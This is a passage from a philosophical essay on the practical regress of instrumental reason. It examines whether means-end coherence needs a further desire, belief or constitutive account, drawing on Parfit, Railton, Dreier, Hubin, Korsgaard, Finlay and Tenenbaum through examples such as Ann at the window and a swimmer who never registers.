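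Philosophers associate this kind of reply with Derek Parfit, who argues in *Normativity* that many writers have rejected normative facts without seriously considering what they would be. One was R. M. Hare, who held that if moral judgments merely stated facts, they could not guide actions. Parfit answers that the thought "I ought to do this" could guide the person who has it, and infers that Hare assumed no such thought could be true. Parfit thinks that normative truths are of a distinctive kind, and that nobody can explain them in other terms, just as nobody can explain time without temporal concepts.

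The reply allows that there may be further normative facts. Perhaps Ann ought to close the window, ought to do what she ought to do, ought to comply with *that* requirement, and so on for ever. This would be harmless, since Carroll's C, D, E and the rest can also all be true at once. Achilles got into trouble because he agreed that the Tortoise had to accept each hypothetical before it could infer Z. A realist gets into similar trouble only by requiring Ann to know and apply each of these facts before she can act, and the claim that normative facts exist does not commit the realist to this.

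So if it is a fact that Ann ought to close the window, she does not need a second fact to give the first one authority. But she could also ask why we should believe there is any such fact about taking means. Etiquette and chess have requirements too, and it is a fact that a bishop must move diagonally, but someone with no interest in chess may have no reason to care. *Against Quietist Normative Realism* argues that realists owe an explanation of what distinguishes the correct normative system from standards that are normative only in this formal sense. The reply does not provide one, since it covers only what follows if the means-end principle is part of the correct system.

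It may be false that Ann ought to do something just because it is a means to her end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the suggestion that instrumental coherence is a standard of proper functioning that gives nobody a reason to comply. On this view, if Ann failed to take the means to her end, she would be defective in the way a slow clock is. She might still have an excellent reason to close the window, such as being cold.

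The reply also does not explain how a person who knows what she ought to do comes to do it. Parfit in effect allows for this gap when he distinguishes "What should I do?" from "What shall I do?". He thinks the first can have a true answer, which a philosopher or friend might give. A person who asks the second is trying to make a decision, which nobody else can make for her. In *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, Clarke-Doane (2026) uses a similar gap to object to realism. He argues that even if there are mind-independent normative truths, and we know many of them, knowing what we ought to do does not settle what to do.

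This is no problem for Parfit if he never claimed that facts make decisions. He claimed that a judgment about what one ought to do *could* guide a person's acts, which can be true even if Ann's judgment doesn't guide hers. A realist might add that rational people do what they judge they ought to do. That may well be true, but like the third line of Hempel's schema, it says what any rational agent will do. To conclude that Ann will close the window, we also need the premise that she is rational, which is about her and not about what she knows.

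*Constructivism and particularism* says the constructivist is asking for norms to govern the step from knowing to doing, not for an extra motivational push. Norms are needed there, on this view, because a person can take that step well or badly. A realist can accept this too, because a norm can govern what someone does even if she never consults it, as the rules of grammar govern the speech of people who could not state them.

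### Whether the judgment is an attitude

The expressivist may think that all this supports Blackburn. If knowing what she ought to do leaves Ann in her chair, perhaps people who do act on such judgments have something other than knowledge. There is a well-known argument of this form about morality:

1. A person who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is motivated, at least to some degree, to do it.
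2. A belief cannot motivate anyone unless she also has a desire or some similar attitude.
3. So the judgment that one ought to do something is not just a belief.

In *Logical expressivism and Carroll's Regress*, Besson compares this with the parallel argument for expressivism about logic. She rejects that argument and defends the view that knowing a principle such as modus ponens is a cognitive state.

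Besson (2019), in *Knowledge of Logical Generality and the Possibility of Deductive Reasoning*, explains why many philosophers have given up that view. They suppose that someone who reasons by modus ponens has to apply her knowledge of the principle to the case at hand, which Paul Boghossian has argued is circular. Suppose a woman sees, by reflection alone, that every inference of the modus ponens form is valid. To use this knowledge to justify an inference about daylight, she has to reason that the inference has this form and is therefore valid. But she can do this only if she can already reason by modus ponens. Besson objects that someone who believes that it is day, and that if it is day it is light, can infer that it is light without applying a general principle in this way.

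Ann can likewise do without the general principle that people ought to take the means to their ends. She can just believe that she ought to close this window. This simplifies her thinking and removes a step that might cause trouble, but it doesn't bring her any closer to closing the window.

Besson's conclusion about logic suggests that the regress does not support Blackburn's view of "ought", though it does not refute that view. Suppose Ann acquires an attitude in favour of closing the window, and that having this attitude is judging that she ought to close it. Either she could have the attitude and stay in her chair, in which case it does no more to move her than a belief would, or having it includes being moved to close the window. But if we can stipulate that an attitude includes being moved, it is unclear why we cannot stipulate the same about a belief.

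An expressivist will answer that a belief cannot include being moved to act. This is the second premise of the argument about morality, and it comes from the Humean theory of motivation, not from the regress. Some philosophers reject it. Besson cites Thomas Nagel and John McDowell as classic defenders of the view that moral judgments are cognitive, and notes that some theories of the mind make a connection with action part of what a belief is. The first premise is also open to doubt, since a severely depressed person may know what she ought to do and feel no inclination to do it. Blackburn may be right about both premises, but he needs arguments other than the regress to support them. His negative claim, that accepting facts does not guarantee action, is correct in Ann's case, and a realist can accept it.

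### How the two failures differ

Up to a point, desires and beliefs fail to move Ann to act for the same reason. Whether we give her an end or a truth, she still has to move from it to the action, and she does not. But she needs a different tendency in each case. To act on the desire to comply with the means-end rule, she would need a tendency to take the means to her ends. To act on the belief that she ought to close the window, she would need a tendency to do what she thinks she ought to do, which a person might have without being moved by her desires.

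Suppose Ann is like this, and until now has had no beliefs about what she ought to do. We convince her that she ought to close the window because it will warm her, and she closes it. If she had learned that the window was broken, she would have given up the belief and stayed in her chair. So she seems to have closed the window as a means to getting warm, and a belief has succeeded where any number of desires failed. But we assumed earlier that nothing else could lead Ann to close the window, and a tendency to do what she thinks she ought to do could lead her to close it.

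It would be strange if Ann needed a belief about what she ought to do before taking each step, first that she ought to stand up, then that she ought to walk round the table, then that she ought to reach for the latch. A toddler who drags a chair to the cupboard probably has no such beliefs, so they cannot be what generally gets people from ends to means. And if Ann lacked the tendency to do what she thinks she ought to do, we could not give it to her by convincing her that she ought to do what she thinks she ought to do, because she would agree and still not stand up.

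Schueler's narrator has the opposite problem. He is good at taking the means to his ends, since he spots gaps in the traffic and runs through them to get to the library, but here he does not do what he thinks he ought to do. Mrs. Ganderhoot could keep adding "oughts" to her list without getting him to act. She might do better to give him a desire, for instance by mentioning that she is the librarian and has the only key.

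## Whether the regress gives instrumental reason a special standing

Mrs. Ganderhoot could use her library key to get the narrator to help her only because he already takes the means to what he wants. Offering someone money or warning him of a danger usually works the same way. The means-end disposition may therefore seem to come before anything else that could move a person to act, and by the practical regress, nobody can acquire it by acting on a desire for it. Railton uses the regress to answer people who ask why they should be practically rational at all, and Dreier uses it to argue that all ultimate reasons for acting are instrumental. Either could be right even if the other is wrong.

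### Railton's answer to the sceptic

Suppose Nora has missed her flight and asks why she should be practically rational. She knows what practical rationality would have required her to do about the passport, but she wants to know why that should matter to her.

Railton (1997), in *On the Hypothetical and Non-Hypothetical in Reasoning about Belief and Action*, looks for reasons or requirements that do not depend on the ends a person happens to have. He starts with belief, where the usual view is that two people with the same evidence and the same background beliefs have the same reasons to believe something, even if their goals differ. He then asks whether action has a similar basis. One of his arguments, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, answers a question like Nora's. It goes roughly as follows:

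1. In asking why she should be practically rational, Nora is asking whether being so would advance her ends.
2. She is therefore already committed to instrumental rationality, if to nothing else.
3. This commitment cannot be just another end of hers, because she would then need a further commitment to take the means to it, and so on.
4. So she cannot dismiss it at will, as she could dismiss an end.
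5. So her sceptical question has an answer.

The third step seems right, and the regress supports it. If Nora wants to learn the cello, she can drop that end and still pursue her others. But she could not reason from any of her ends to the means if taking the means were only another of her ends.

Whether the first step is true depends on what Nora has in mind. If she is wondering whether people who plan less are happier, she is asking about her ends, and Railton is right that she is relying on means-end reasoning. But she might be wondering whether there is any reason to take the means to one's ends, as she might wonder whether there is any reason to keep promises to the dead. Someone can wonder about this without expecting the answer to get her anything, as Ann could in her chair.

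The word "committed" in the second step can mean either that Nora is disposed to reason in a certain way or that she is bound to. Her question is evidence that she has the disposition, but she was asking whether she is bound to reason that way.

The encyclopedia makes a related objection, citing Wedgwood's *Railton on Normativity* (2005). Nora may think of instrumental rationality as a capacity she exercises on her ends rather than as an end itself, in which case the regress does not arise. She can still ask why she should exercise that capacity.

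Suppose someone asks aloud why she should ever speak. Pointing out that she is speaking now gives her no reason to speak tomorrow, and she could still take a vow of silence. A defender of Railton might reply that means-end reasoning is different, because Nora could not deliberately give it up without taking some means to doing so. But she would need to take only one. Suppose a gang can force her to work for them only as long as she takes the means to staying alive, and she has a pill that would suspend her means-end disposition for a week. She might have good reason to swallow the pill. She would be using the disposition in swallowing it, but this does not show that she ought to keep it.

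Even if Nora could not get rid of the disposition, the fifth step would not follow from the fourth. Most people who look at certain optical illusions cannot help seeing one line as longer than another, even after measuring both, but they have no reason to conclude that it is longer.

Nora's question may also concern a single occasion. The encyclopedia describes a man who cannot shake off an intention to kill his boss. On a view it associates with Joseph Raz, his taking the means to that end has no value, however well the same capacity serves him elsewhere. If he asks why he should be coherent in this case, the fact that he relies on means-end reasoning in general does not answer his question.

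Railton's regress argument answers a sceptic who says that taking means to her ends is something she happens to do, like playing the cello, and can give up in the same way. It does not answer Wedgwood's sceptic, because it does not show that having the capacity for means-end reasoning gives her reason to use it. Railton also offers arguments about what belief and action consist in, and one of them might supply this step.

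### Dreier's argument for instrumentalism

Dreier's conclusion is about what reasons there are. The revised version of his essay, "Humean Doubts about Categorical Imperatives", appeared in Millgram's collection *Varieties of Practical Reasoning* (2001). A categorical imperative, in Kant's terminology, applies to people whatever they want, as in "If someone is drowning nearby, offer assistance". "If you intend to go to law school, take the entrance exam" is hypothetical, because it does not apply to anyone whose ends the exam would not serve.

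Many philosophers find categorical reasons puzzling but not instrumental ones. Jollimore says that almost everyone treats instrumental reasons as "automatic", meaning that showing an action would achieve someone's ends is enough to show that she has a reason to do it. Philosophers are less willing to say the same about showing that morality requires an action. Dreier's argument would justify treating the two cases differently.

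In the normal case, we can give someone a reason to believe Q by getting her to believe P and "if P then Q". We cannot do this with the Tortoise, who does not use modus ponens. Dreier thinks that we are equally unable to give practical reasons to someone who does not pass from ends to means. His argument seems to need four steps:

1. Nobody can give reasons for acting to a person who lacks the means-end disposition.
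2. So accepting instrumental rationality is a necessary condition of being open to reasons for acting.
3. No other practical principle is necessary in this way.
4. So "the only ultimate sort of reasons are instrumental reasons".

Without something like the third step, the argument would leave room for other principles with the same standing.

"Giving someone a reason" is ambiguous. Suppose we tell Ann that her chair is on fire, and she stays in it. If giving her a reason means getting her to respond to it, we have failed. But it is natural to say that she had an excellent reason to get up and did not respond to it. In that case the first step is true only of responding to reasons, and a conclusion about what reasons *there are* needs more support.

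The first step may not be true even of responding. If Ann tended to do what she thought she ought to do, she could be moved by the thought that she ought to close the window. She might also respond to a reason that has nothing to do with bringing anything about. The encyclopedia points out that the reason for an action may be that it honours or respects something of value. Suppose Ann is humming when the bells announce a minute's silence for the dead, and she stops. She need not be trying to achieve anything by stopping.

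A defender of Dreier could say that Ann wants to show respect, and that being silent is her means of showing it. This is correct on the broad use of "means" that Hubin favours. But on that use, almost anything a person does for a reason counts as taking a means, including helping Mrs. Ganderhoot because one ought to. The broad use therefore makes the first step easier to defend, but leaves a conclusion that no longer excludes much of what an opponent of instrumentalism believes in.

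### From receiving reasons to what the reasons are

Dreier's conclusion does not follow even if all his premises are true, as the example of being awake shows. A man must be awake to receive reasons, and he cannot wake himself by accepting a reason to wake up, because he cannot accept reasons in his sleep. But if he wakes up with a toothache, his reason to see a dentist ultimately comes from the toothache, not from being awake.

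Someone might object that being awake is too general a condition to compare with a principle of reasoning. Jollimore's parallel with belief avoids this objection, because the condition it uses is modus ponens. An argument like Dreier's would run as follows:

1. Nobody can reason with the Tortoise, because it does not use modus ponens.
2. So using modus ponens is a necessary condition of being open to reasons for belief.
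3. So the only ultimate reasons for belief are reasons of modus ponens.

This conclusion is hard to believe. If Nora sees rain through the window, she has a reason to believe that it is raining, and she need not infer this from a conditional. According to the encyclopedia, which cites Jollimore, it is not even obvious that someone has reason to believe Q only if she is disposed to reach it by modus ponens. Her good reasons for believing P and "if P then Q" may be enough, or the available evidence may support Q however she is disposed to reason from it. Jollimore also notes that purely formal methods work only on what we give them, so we need some other method to supply the starting points.

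Jollimore extends the parallel to science and morality. A person could accept every rule of logic and still doubt whether scientific evidence is any guide to the truth. Jollimore thinks it would be going too far to call this person irrational, though we might well call him unreasonable. He suggests that we could regard someone who rejects moral reasons in the same way. Moral reasons would then be in the same position as scientific evidence, and hardly anyone concludes that there is no scientific evidence just because someone could doubt it in this way.

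An instrumentalist can answer that evidence bears on what to believe regardless of what anyone wants, but nothing similar bears on which ends to have. If so, a person's desires are the only available starting points for practical reasoning, and all reasons for acting depend on them. This may be true, but it is a claim about where ends come from, and most of the disagreement between followers of Hume and followers of Kant is about whether to accept it. The regress concerns the step from an end to a means, so it applies in the same way wherever the end came from. Someone who thinks the relief of suffering is worth pursuing whatever anyone wants can accept everything the regress shows about Ann.

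### Whether other requirements have the same standing

Dreier's third step, that no other principle is necessary for receiving reasons, also needs a defence. *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* cites a 1996 work of his as an example of the once-common view that practical rationality consists wholly in instrumental rationality. It also mentions two other standard examples of what rationality requires: coherence between what a person believes she ought to do and what she intends, and consistency among her intentions.

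Consistency also leads to a regress. Suppose Nora intends to spend all of Saturday at her sister's and all of Saturday painting her kitchen, and she knows that she cannot do both. We persuade her also to intend to keep her intentions consistent. She now has three intentions that she cannot carry out together, and she still has to give one up. If we add an intention to act on the third, she has four, with the same conflict. She lacks the tendency to revise her intentions when they conflict, and she cannot acquire it simply by forming more intentions.

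The two regresses are alike, and Brunero's account would explain why. He holds that the first arises just because instrumental rationality involves a higher-order commitment to combine an end with the means. If he is right, we should expect a regress wherever rationality requires people to combine attitudes, or to avoid combining them, and someone tries to add that requirement as a further attitude. So the regress does not favour instrumentalism over views that recognise several such requirements.

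Dreier could still say that the means-end disposition is special because people cannot do without it but can do without the others. The toddler who drags a chair to the cupboard has no beliefs about what she ought to do, but we can still get her to put her shoes on by promising her a biscuit. A woman with conflicting plans for Saturday can still listen to reasons for either of them. This is a fair reply, and the means-end disposition may be more basic in human psychology than the others. But even if every creature that responds to reasons has this disposition and some have no other, adults may still have reasons to which toddlers cannot respond.

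### Two claims inside the Humean view

Hubin is sympathetic to the view that Dreier defends, but his case for it does not use the regress. Hubin divides what philosophers call Humeanism into two claims. He calls one of them pure instrumentalism. It holds that someone who has a reason for an end has a reason for the means to it, and leaves open where reasons come from. The other is the thesis of desire-based reasons, on which a person's reasons ultimately come from her own desires, values and concerns. ("Humean" is a label of convenience here, since Hubin doubts that Hume had a theory of practical rationality.)

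Hubin thinks that pure instrumentalism, carefully stated, is uncontroversial and probably a conceptual truth, and he reads Kant as accepting it. The real disagreement is over the thesis of desire-based reasons, which neither entails pure instrumentalism nor follows from it. If the regress establishes anything about reasons, it presumably concerns how they pass from ends to means. Dreier's conclusion that the only ultimate reasons are instrumental seems to amount to the thesis of desire-based reasons, which needs a separate argument.

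Hubin argues for it by appealing to motivation. Reasons should be the kind of thing that moves people, and a person's desires typically do move her. But they do not always, because people can be irrational, so a Humean can promise only that someone will respond to her reasons *in so far as she is rational*. Korsgaard had pointed out that defenders of any theory can promise this. A utilitarian can say that perfectly rational people are moved by the general happiness, and that anyone who is not moved by it is irrational.

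According to Hubin, the Humean's criticism is still different because it appeals to something the person criticised already cares about. If we tell a thief that stealing is wrong, he can reply that he does not care about morality. If we tell him that immorality is irrational, he can reply that he does not care about that kind of rationality either. But if we tell Nora that she is letting her passport lapse and will miss a trip she wants to take, she cannot reply that she does not care about the trip. If she ignores the criticism, she shows a different kind of defect from the thief's.

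This is a real advantage, but it is less clear how much it achieves. Ann can accept the criticism in full and still stay in her chair. Hubin says that the criticism has motivational force even when the motivation is "anomalously absent". Jollimore remarks that Hubin makes a concession here without drawing any sceptical conclusion about the force of the charge. Even Nora could perhaps dismiss the word "irrational", though she cannot be indifferent to missing the trip.

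A criticism can also be correct even if the person it concerns does not care about it, as when a careless historian does not mind that his dates are wrong. If only criticisms that people cannot help caring about gave them reasons, the thief would have no reason to stop, which Hubin's opponents deny. Hubin claims only to defend one advertised advantage of Humeanism. He only suspects that rival theories cannot match it, and he admits that it does not settle the matter.

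Hubin also allows that some practical thought is not about means. When people ask whether they have reason to be moral, they may be checking what they want, or what being moral would get them. But sometimes, he thinks, they are trying out a way of valuing things to decide whether to adopt it. This is closer to creating an outlook than to discovering one, and describing it as a search for the means to something already desired would distort it. An instrumentalist who agrees cannot hold that all deliberation is about means.

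### Whether the instrumental principle can stand alone

In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, Korsgaard (1997) argues that practical reason can't require people to take the means to their ends, as the instrumental principle says, unless there are also ends that they are required to have. Most philosophers take the instrumental principle for granted and ask whether practical reason requires anything more, such as prudence or morality. In the paper's abstract, Korsgaard therefore calls it incoherent to hold that the instrumental principle is the only requirement of practical reason.

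Hubin's 2001 paper sets out part of her case and replies to it. It begins with a king from *The Little Prince* who cannot bear disobedience. When the prince yawns, the king forbids it, but on learning that the prince cannot help it, he orders him to yawn. When the prince asks for a sunset, the king promises to command one, consults an almanac, and says it will happen at about twenty to eight. Nobody disobeys him, because he fits his commands to what was going to happen anyway.

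An instrumental principle would be empty if a person's preferences consisted in her choices or her dispositions to choose, as some economists have held. On this view, if Ann stays in her chair when she could close the window, she prefers the cold. Whatever she did, she could not fail to pursue what she wants. To avoid this result, a Humean has to distinguish what Ann really wants from what she does. Korsgaard says he must then also hold that people ought to pursue what they really want. That is a claim about which ends to pursue, so it goes beyond saying that people ought to take the means to their ends.

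Hubin answers that the Humean was saying this all along, so it is not an addition to his view. But he thinks that a deeper worry lies behind Korsgaard's objection. A Humean appears to accept three claims:

1. Practical reason endorses something only because it serves a person's ends.
2. Ends cannot pass on reasons unless there are reasons for the ends.
3. Reason does not endorse or condemn anyone's ultimate ends in themselves.

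If all three are true, practical reason endorses nothing, because it only passes endorsement from ends to means and no end is endorsed to begin with.

Hubin gives up the second claim, and explains how he can do so by comparing reasons to laws. Legal positivists hold that law is entirely made by humans. A by-law is valid because a council made it under a statute, and the statute is valid because a legislature passed it in the proper way. Hans Kelsen said that we presuppose the validity of the most basic rule. H. L. A. Hart thought it was a mistake to ask what makes that rule valid, because it sets the test of validity for the other rules and is neither valid nor invalid itself. People in the society simply accept and use it. Hart compared it with the metre bar in Paris, which was the final test of whether anything measured a metre, so nobody could sensibly ask whether the bar itself was correct.

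Similarly, Hubin says, Nora's ultimate ends are neither advisable nor inadvisable. They are brute facts about her. Calling it rationally advisable to hand in the form just means that doing so stands in the right relation to those facts. The chain of reasons does not need a first reason, and in this sense the norms of instrumental rationality neither have nor need a further ground.

This position is coherent, and it answers the charge that instrumentalism contradicts itself. But Hubin acknowledges that the Humean can keep the instrumental principle without a further ground only by claiming less for it. Someone whose lawyer tells him that he has a legal reason to do something may correctly think that this is of no importance to what he should do. Rational advisability, as Hubin understands it, is also advisability from one point of view among others, and he says that he would urge people with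 Nazi values to act *against* their reasons in this sense. His version of the thesis that all ultimate reasons are instrumental is therefore weaker than it sounds. The Humean can accept that moral evaluations of what people do may be in order, and denies only that they are evaluations of rational advisability.

Korsgaard's claim is more convincing about reasons than about coherence. If the only truth about reasons were that they pass from ends to means, there would be no reasons to pass on, as the encyclopedia also notes. But at least on the wide-scope reading, a person can be means-end incoherent even if no end is worth having, just as two beliefs can contradict each other when there is no evidence for either.

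Kant's examples fit this. A doctor who does not intend what he believes necessary to cure his patient and a poisoner who does not intend what he believes necessary to kill his victim are incoherent in the same way. If the requirement held only for ends that people ought to have, the poisoner would not violate it. Wallace describes a "moralizing tendency" to suppose that the requirements of instrumental reason apply only to certain ends. The poisoner example is a reason to resist it. Korsgaard could reply that the poisoner's incoherence is compatible with her claim that there must be *some* required ends. But she would then have to explain how a requirement to pursue quite different ends makes it a mistake for him not to intend the means to his own.

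One could also accept Korsgaard's argument against stopping at instrumentalism but draw the opposite conclusion. According to *Practical Nihilism*, the argument shows at most that one cannot stop there. One could go on to hold that reason also prescribes ends, or one could accept the nihilist view that there are no requirements of practical reason at all. Korsgaard takes the first view because she thinks nihilism is not an option. If it is an option, her argument is incomplete.

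*Against All Reason* discusses a related argument from the means-end rule to other requirements. Dreier's rule applies to Ann whether or not she wants to comply with it, so it seems to be a requirement that does not depend on that desire. Opponents of desire-based views say that anyone who accepts one such requirement has no principled ground for rejecting others, such as a requirement to be moral. Dreier has a possible ground, since he thinks that only the means-end rule is a condition of receiving reasons. Even without one, removing an objection to moral requirements does not show that there are any. *Against All Reason* also questions whether the means-end rule is a requirement at all, arguing that no interpretation of the supposed instrumental norm meets two conditions it should meet, one of which is that people must be able to violate it.

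Some scholars think that Hume was a sceptic about practical reason rather than an instrumentalist. On their reading, he held that reason discovers what is true and false, and that passions and actions are neither, so strictly speaking only a belief can be unreasonable. An example of Broome's, retold in the encyclopedia, shows what such a sceptic has to accept. A man knows that his hotel is on fire and that he can escape only if he intends to go through the open window. He intends to live, but he sits on the windowsill singing happily until the flames reach him. He has no false beliefs, so Hume would have to say either that nobody could behave like this or that the man is not being irrational. Most people will think that he is being irrational, and they can think so without first deciding whether he was required to want to live.

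## Whether means-end coherence is part of what it is to have an end

Broome's man on the windowsill of a burning hotel intends to live and knows how to escape, but he sings until the flames reach him. An observer might doubt that he intends to live, because if he did, he would go through the window. On this view, taking the means is part of having the end, so nothing in addition to the end is needed to explain why people take the means. A claim that something is part of what it is to have an end, to will or to be an agent is called a constitutive claim.

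### What the regress leaves out

Even if the practical regress shows that the means-end disposition is not a further desire, it does not follow that the disposition is part of what it is to have a desire or intention. It could be something that people need besides their ends. Similarly, in a town without postmen, nobody can get a letter delivered by posting a second letter that asks for the first to be delivered. Delivery is therefore not a further letter, yet it is not part of what it is to be a letter either, since a letter that stays in the box is still a letter.

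It would not help to suppose that everyone necessarily has the desire that Ann acquired, the desire to take the means to her ends. Tanyi (2017), in *Circularity, Naturalism, and Desire-Based Reasons*, sets out an argument of Korsgaard's against a similar suggestion. Someone might say that people have reason to take means because they necessarily have the end of doing so, and taking means serves this end. But this reasoning goes from an end to what serves it, so it already relies on the principle it was supposed to support. What we need is a premise about ends themselves, that nothing counts as a person's end unless it has some connection with her taking the means. The connection could be of three strengths:

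- Someone who has an end always intends what she believes to be the necessary means.
- Someone who has an end usually tends to take the means, though she may fail.
- Someone who has an end is committed to taking the means, even when she fails.

The regress by itself supports none of these. The story about Ann supposes that she has an end but no tendency to take means. If that is possible, having an end does not require such a tendency, and if it is not, something other than the regress has to show this. The regress can also be stated without Ann, by pointing out that the disposition either operates on a new desire or does not, but that is true whatever an end is. The regress does rule out one version of the claim about commitment, on which the commitment is a further end that the person has to serve, but it does not show that people have any other kind of commitment.

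### Kant's remark and Finlay's argument

The strongest claim comes from Kant, whom Korsgaard (2024) quotes in *How We Can Be Free* as saying that "whoever wills the end also wills" the indispensable means to it that are within his power. Kant called this analytic, meaning that it follows from the concept of willing. To will an end is to set oneself to cause it, not just to want it, and a person causes things by using means. If Nora wills to renew her passport, she has set herself to do what will renew it.

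As Stephen Finlay notes in *Against All Reason*, Kant thought that his remark was true only insofar as people are rational, which they sometimes are not. Without that qualification, the remark implies that nobody could be in Nora's position, intending to renew her passport but not intending the one thing she believes will renew it. Finlay thinks that the remark is true even without the qualification, and that there is therefore no rational requirement to take the means to one's ends.

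He sets two conditions for such a requirement. People must be able to violate it, because a principle that nobody can break cannot guide anybody. It must also be reasonable to expect of everyone, so that nobody who understands it can sensibly ask why she should comply. Finlay starts from the everyday thought that if you want something, you should do what achieves it, and he revises this wherever it asks too much:

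- Someone can give his wife a sapphire ring for their anniversary only by stealing one. He could reasonably give up the plan, so the requirement must allow people to drop their ends.
- Someone values world peace but believes that only the slaughter of half the world's population would bring it about. She need neither start killing nor stop valuing peace, so the requirement must concern what people intend and not what they desire or value.
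- Someone sets out to do what is necessary but trips because his shoelaces are tied together. He may be clumsy, but he is not irrational, so the requirement cannot be that he succeeds.

The result is that someone who intends an end, and believes that an action open to her is necessary for it, ought either to intend that action or to stop intending the end. This requirement is close to Broome's formula. Finlay agrees that it is reasonable to expect everyone to meet it, but he argues that nobody can violate it.

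His argument starts from the premise that to intend an end is to intend to act so as to bring it about. To intend the necessary means, whatever they may be, is also to intend to act so as to bring the end about. So anyone who intends the end also intends "the necessary means", under that description. It is harder to show that she intends the particular action she believes to be necessary, because people do not intend everything they know they are doing. Someone who turns on a light to avoid stepping on a kitten may know that he is also startling the fish without intending to startle them.

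Finlay explains the difference by comparing an intention to a target that a person keeps tracking as he deliberates. If the bulb fails, the man will look for another way to light the room, but if the fish sleep on, he will not look for another way to startle them. Finlay thinks that a belief about necessary means adds to what the man tracks. While he believes he must light the room to see the kitten, in trying to see it he will also track lighting the room, and to track something in this way is to intend it.

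This last step is doubtful. People's efforts do usually turn to whatever they believe necessary, but that is just what the means-end disposition does, and Finlay's argument requires that the disposition could never fail to operate. Brunero points out in *The Extended Theory of Instrumental Rationality and Means-Ends Coherence* that nobody can update their attitudes instantly. A woman who intends to swim in a race and has just learned that she must register for it may therefore take a moment to form the intention to register. Nobody would call this delay irrational, but during it she has the end and the belief without the intention. If this combination can last for a second, it is hard to see why it could not last for an hour.

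Finlay might reply that being disposed to steer towards registering is enough for her to intend to register, even if she has not started to do so. But something could stop that disposition from taking effect for the whole hour. She would then count as intending to register throughout while doing nothing about it, and Finlay would have shown only that people who have ends tend to take the means.

### Apparent cases of irrationality

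Many people will also reject Finlay's conclusion because they think they have seen someone violate the requirement. Finlay discusses a smoker who has resolved to give up but lights another cigarette. As Finlay points out, this smoker may not be violating the requirement. He could smoke this cigarette and still give up tomorrow, which is partly why he finds it so hard to stop. Let us suppose instead that he resolves never to smoke again, starting now, and soon afterwards lights up.

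Finlay cannot imagine that this man still intends never to smoke again. He thinks the man has given up that end, and perhaps adopted a new one by swearing that this cigarette will be the last. Or the man may have deceived himself, for instance by telling himself that his deadline has not yet passed in the Pacific time zone. He may still *wish* never to smoke again, but a wish is not an intention. Finlay says much the same about Korsgaard's example of a woman who is determined to overcome her fear of roller coasters but walks away in terror when the moment comes. He thinks that by then she is no longer resolved to ride.

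These descriptions probably fit many real smokers and frightened riders, but they fit one of Brunero's examples less easily. A swimmer has for some time intended to swim in a race tomorrow and believed that to do so he must intend to register online. Other people have pointed this out and given him time to think about it. Registration is about to close, but he still does not intend to register. We can add that he turns down an invitation for tomorrow because of the race, and tells his sister where to stand for a good view.

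So the swimmer is planning around the race. Wallace, drawing on Michael Bratman, thinks that playing a role in such planning is part of what makes something an intention about the future. If the swimmer had given up the end, we would expect him to change his other plans too. A defender of Finlay could insist that he has given it up without noticing. But the only evidence for this is that he does not intend to register, and the dispute is about whether someone in that position can still have the end.

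Joseph Raz suggests that a person's feelings can help settle such cases. If someone does not take the means and feels no conflict, guilt or remorse, this shows that he does not have the end. Finlay replies that people can feel guilty about something they merely desired, or thought they ought to have intended. Finlay is right that guilt alone is weak evidence of an intention, but the swimmer's plans are better evidence.

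Finlay finds forgotten intentions more troublesome. A person can intend something while thinking about something else, and rage or grief can make her overlook it. She then fails to take means that she in some sense believes are necessary. Finlay suggests that this may be a failure of memory rather than practical reason, or that she does not really have the intention at that moment. Neither reply applies to the swimmer, who has just had both his end and the means pointed out to him.

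Even if Finlay were right, people could still criticise each other as irrational. In his example, a football player commits a foul in a fit of temper, and his team loses the game because of it. Finlay thinks we call this irrational because a passing urge has defeated one of the player's lasting desires. He compares this with a view Niko Kolodny defended in 2005, that when we criticise someone in this way we point out what is wrong with her behaviour from her own point of view. We could criticise the smoker in the same way. The swimmer's case is harder to explain like this, because he may have no urge that competes with registering.

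### How much failure is compatible with having an end

The claim that people with ends tend to take the means is much easier to believe. It allows for the swimmer, as the dispositional account of desire allowed for Nora. But it raises the question of how often someone can fail to take the means before we should say she does not have the end.

Sergio Tenenbaum's work on actions that take time suggests we should not expect an exact answer. In *Rational Powers in Action III*, a summary of part of his 2020 book, he describes someone who turns on the oven, stops to do something else, whips some eggs, listens to the radio for a minute, and then measures the flour. He calls baking a cake a "gappy" action, because a person does other things during it. She is still baking while the radio is on, and if a friend phones for help moving house, she will say she can't come because she is baking a cake.

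She can't listen for ever, because the eggs will turn to mush. But there may be no exact moment when it becomes too late, since she hasn't settled how good the cake must be or when it must be ready. There may also be no exact moment when she stops having the end. If she listens all afternoon, she may have stopped baking at some point, or she may have gone on intending to bake and failed. We can't tell which from the number of hours, but it would help to know whether she was still turning down invitations because of the cake.

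Korsgaard argues that if a person always let "difficulty or dread or dullness" derail her, she would never will an end. Her desires would move her in turn, and her will would do nothing. This seems plausible of someone like Ann, at least if the claim is about willing and not just wanting. But an argument about someone who always fails may not give people who sometimes succeed, even if they often fail, any reason to take the means today.

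### The single occasion

Finlay objects to Korsgaard's account of why we should take the means to our ends. If the only danger is that someone who never or seldom does so will have no will, it seems quite reasonable to ignore the requirement on many occasions, as one might ignore the advice to brush one's teeth. Nora has taken the means to thousands of ends, so she will still have ends if she stays at home this afternoon and lets the passport office close. If her only reason to be coherent is that she would otherwise have no ends, she has no reason to be coherent this afternoon.

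Tenenbaum has a partial answer. Someone wasting time online can ask whether reading one more post will make a difference to her career. It won't, but if she reasons this way all day, she will get no work done. Tenenbaum also discusses Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer, who wears a device that gives her electric shocks. She gets $100,000 each time she turns it up by one setting, and she can barely tell one setting from the next, if at all. Each increase seems worth the money, but at the highest settings she would gladly give back all the money to be rid of the device.

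Tenenbaum concludes that whether someone is rational over a stretch of time does not depend only on whether she is rational at each moment in it. The baker may keep listening at any given moment, but she must stop at some point. Similarly, a person could be required to brush her teeth often enough without being required to brush them on any particular evening. So there can be something wrong with a long series of omissions even if no single omission does harm.

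This does not answer Nora, who is asking only about this afternoon. Her office closes at a definite time, and it seems wrong for her not to intend to go before then, whatever she does on other days. Tenenbaum can agree, but only because his theory derives the requirement from the end she is pursuing, not from her general tendency to take means.

A defender of the tendency claim could accept the objection and say that her claim is about what ends are, and that she never meant it to give anyone a reason to be coherent. This position is consistent, but someone who holds it cannot use the claim to explain what is wrong with Nora.

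### Korsgaard on willing

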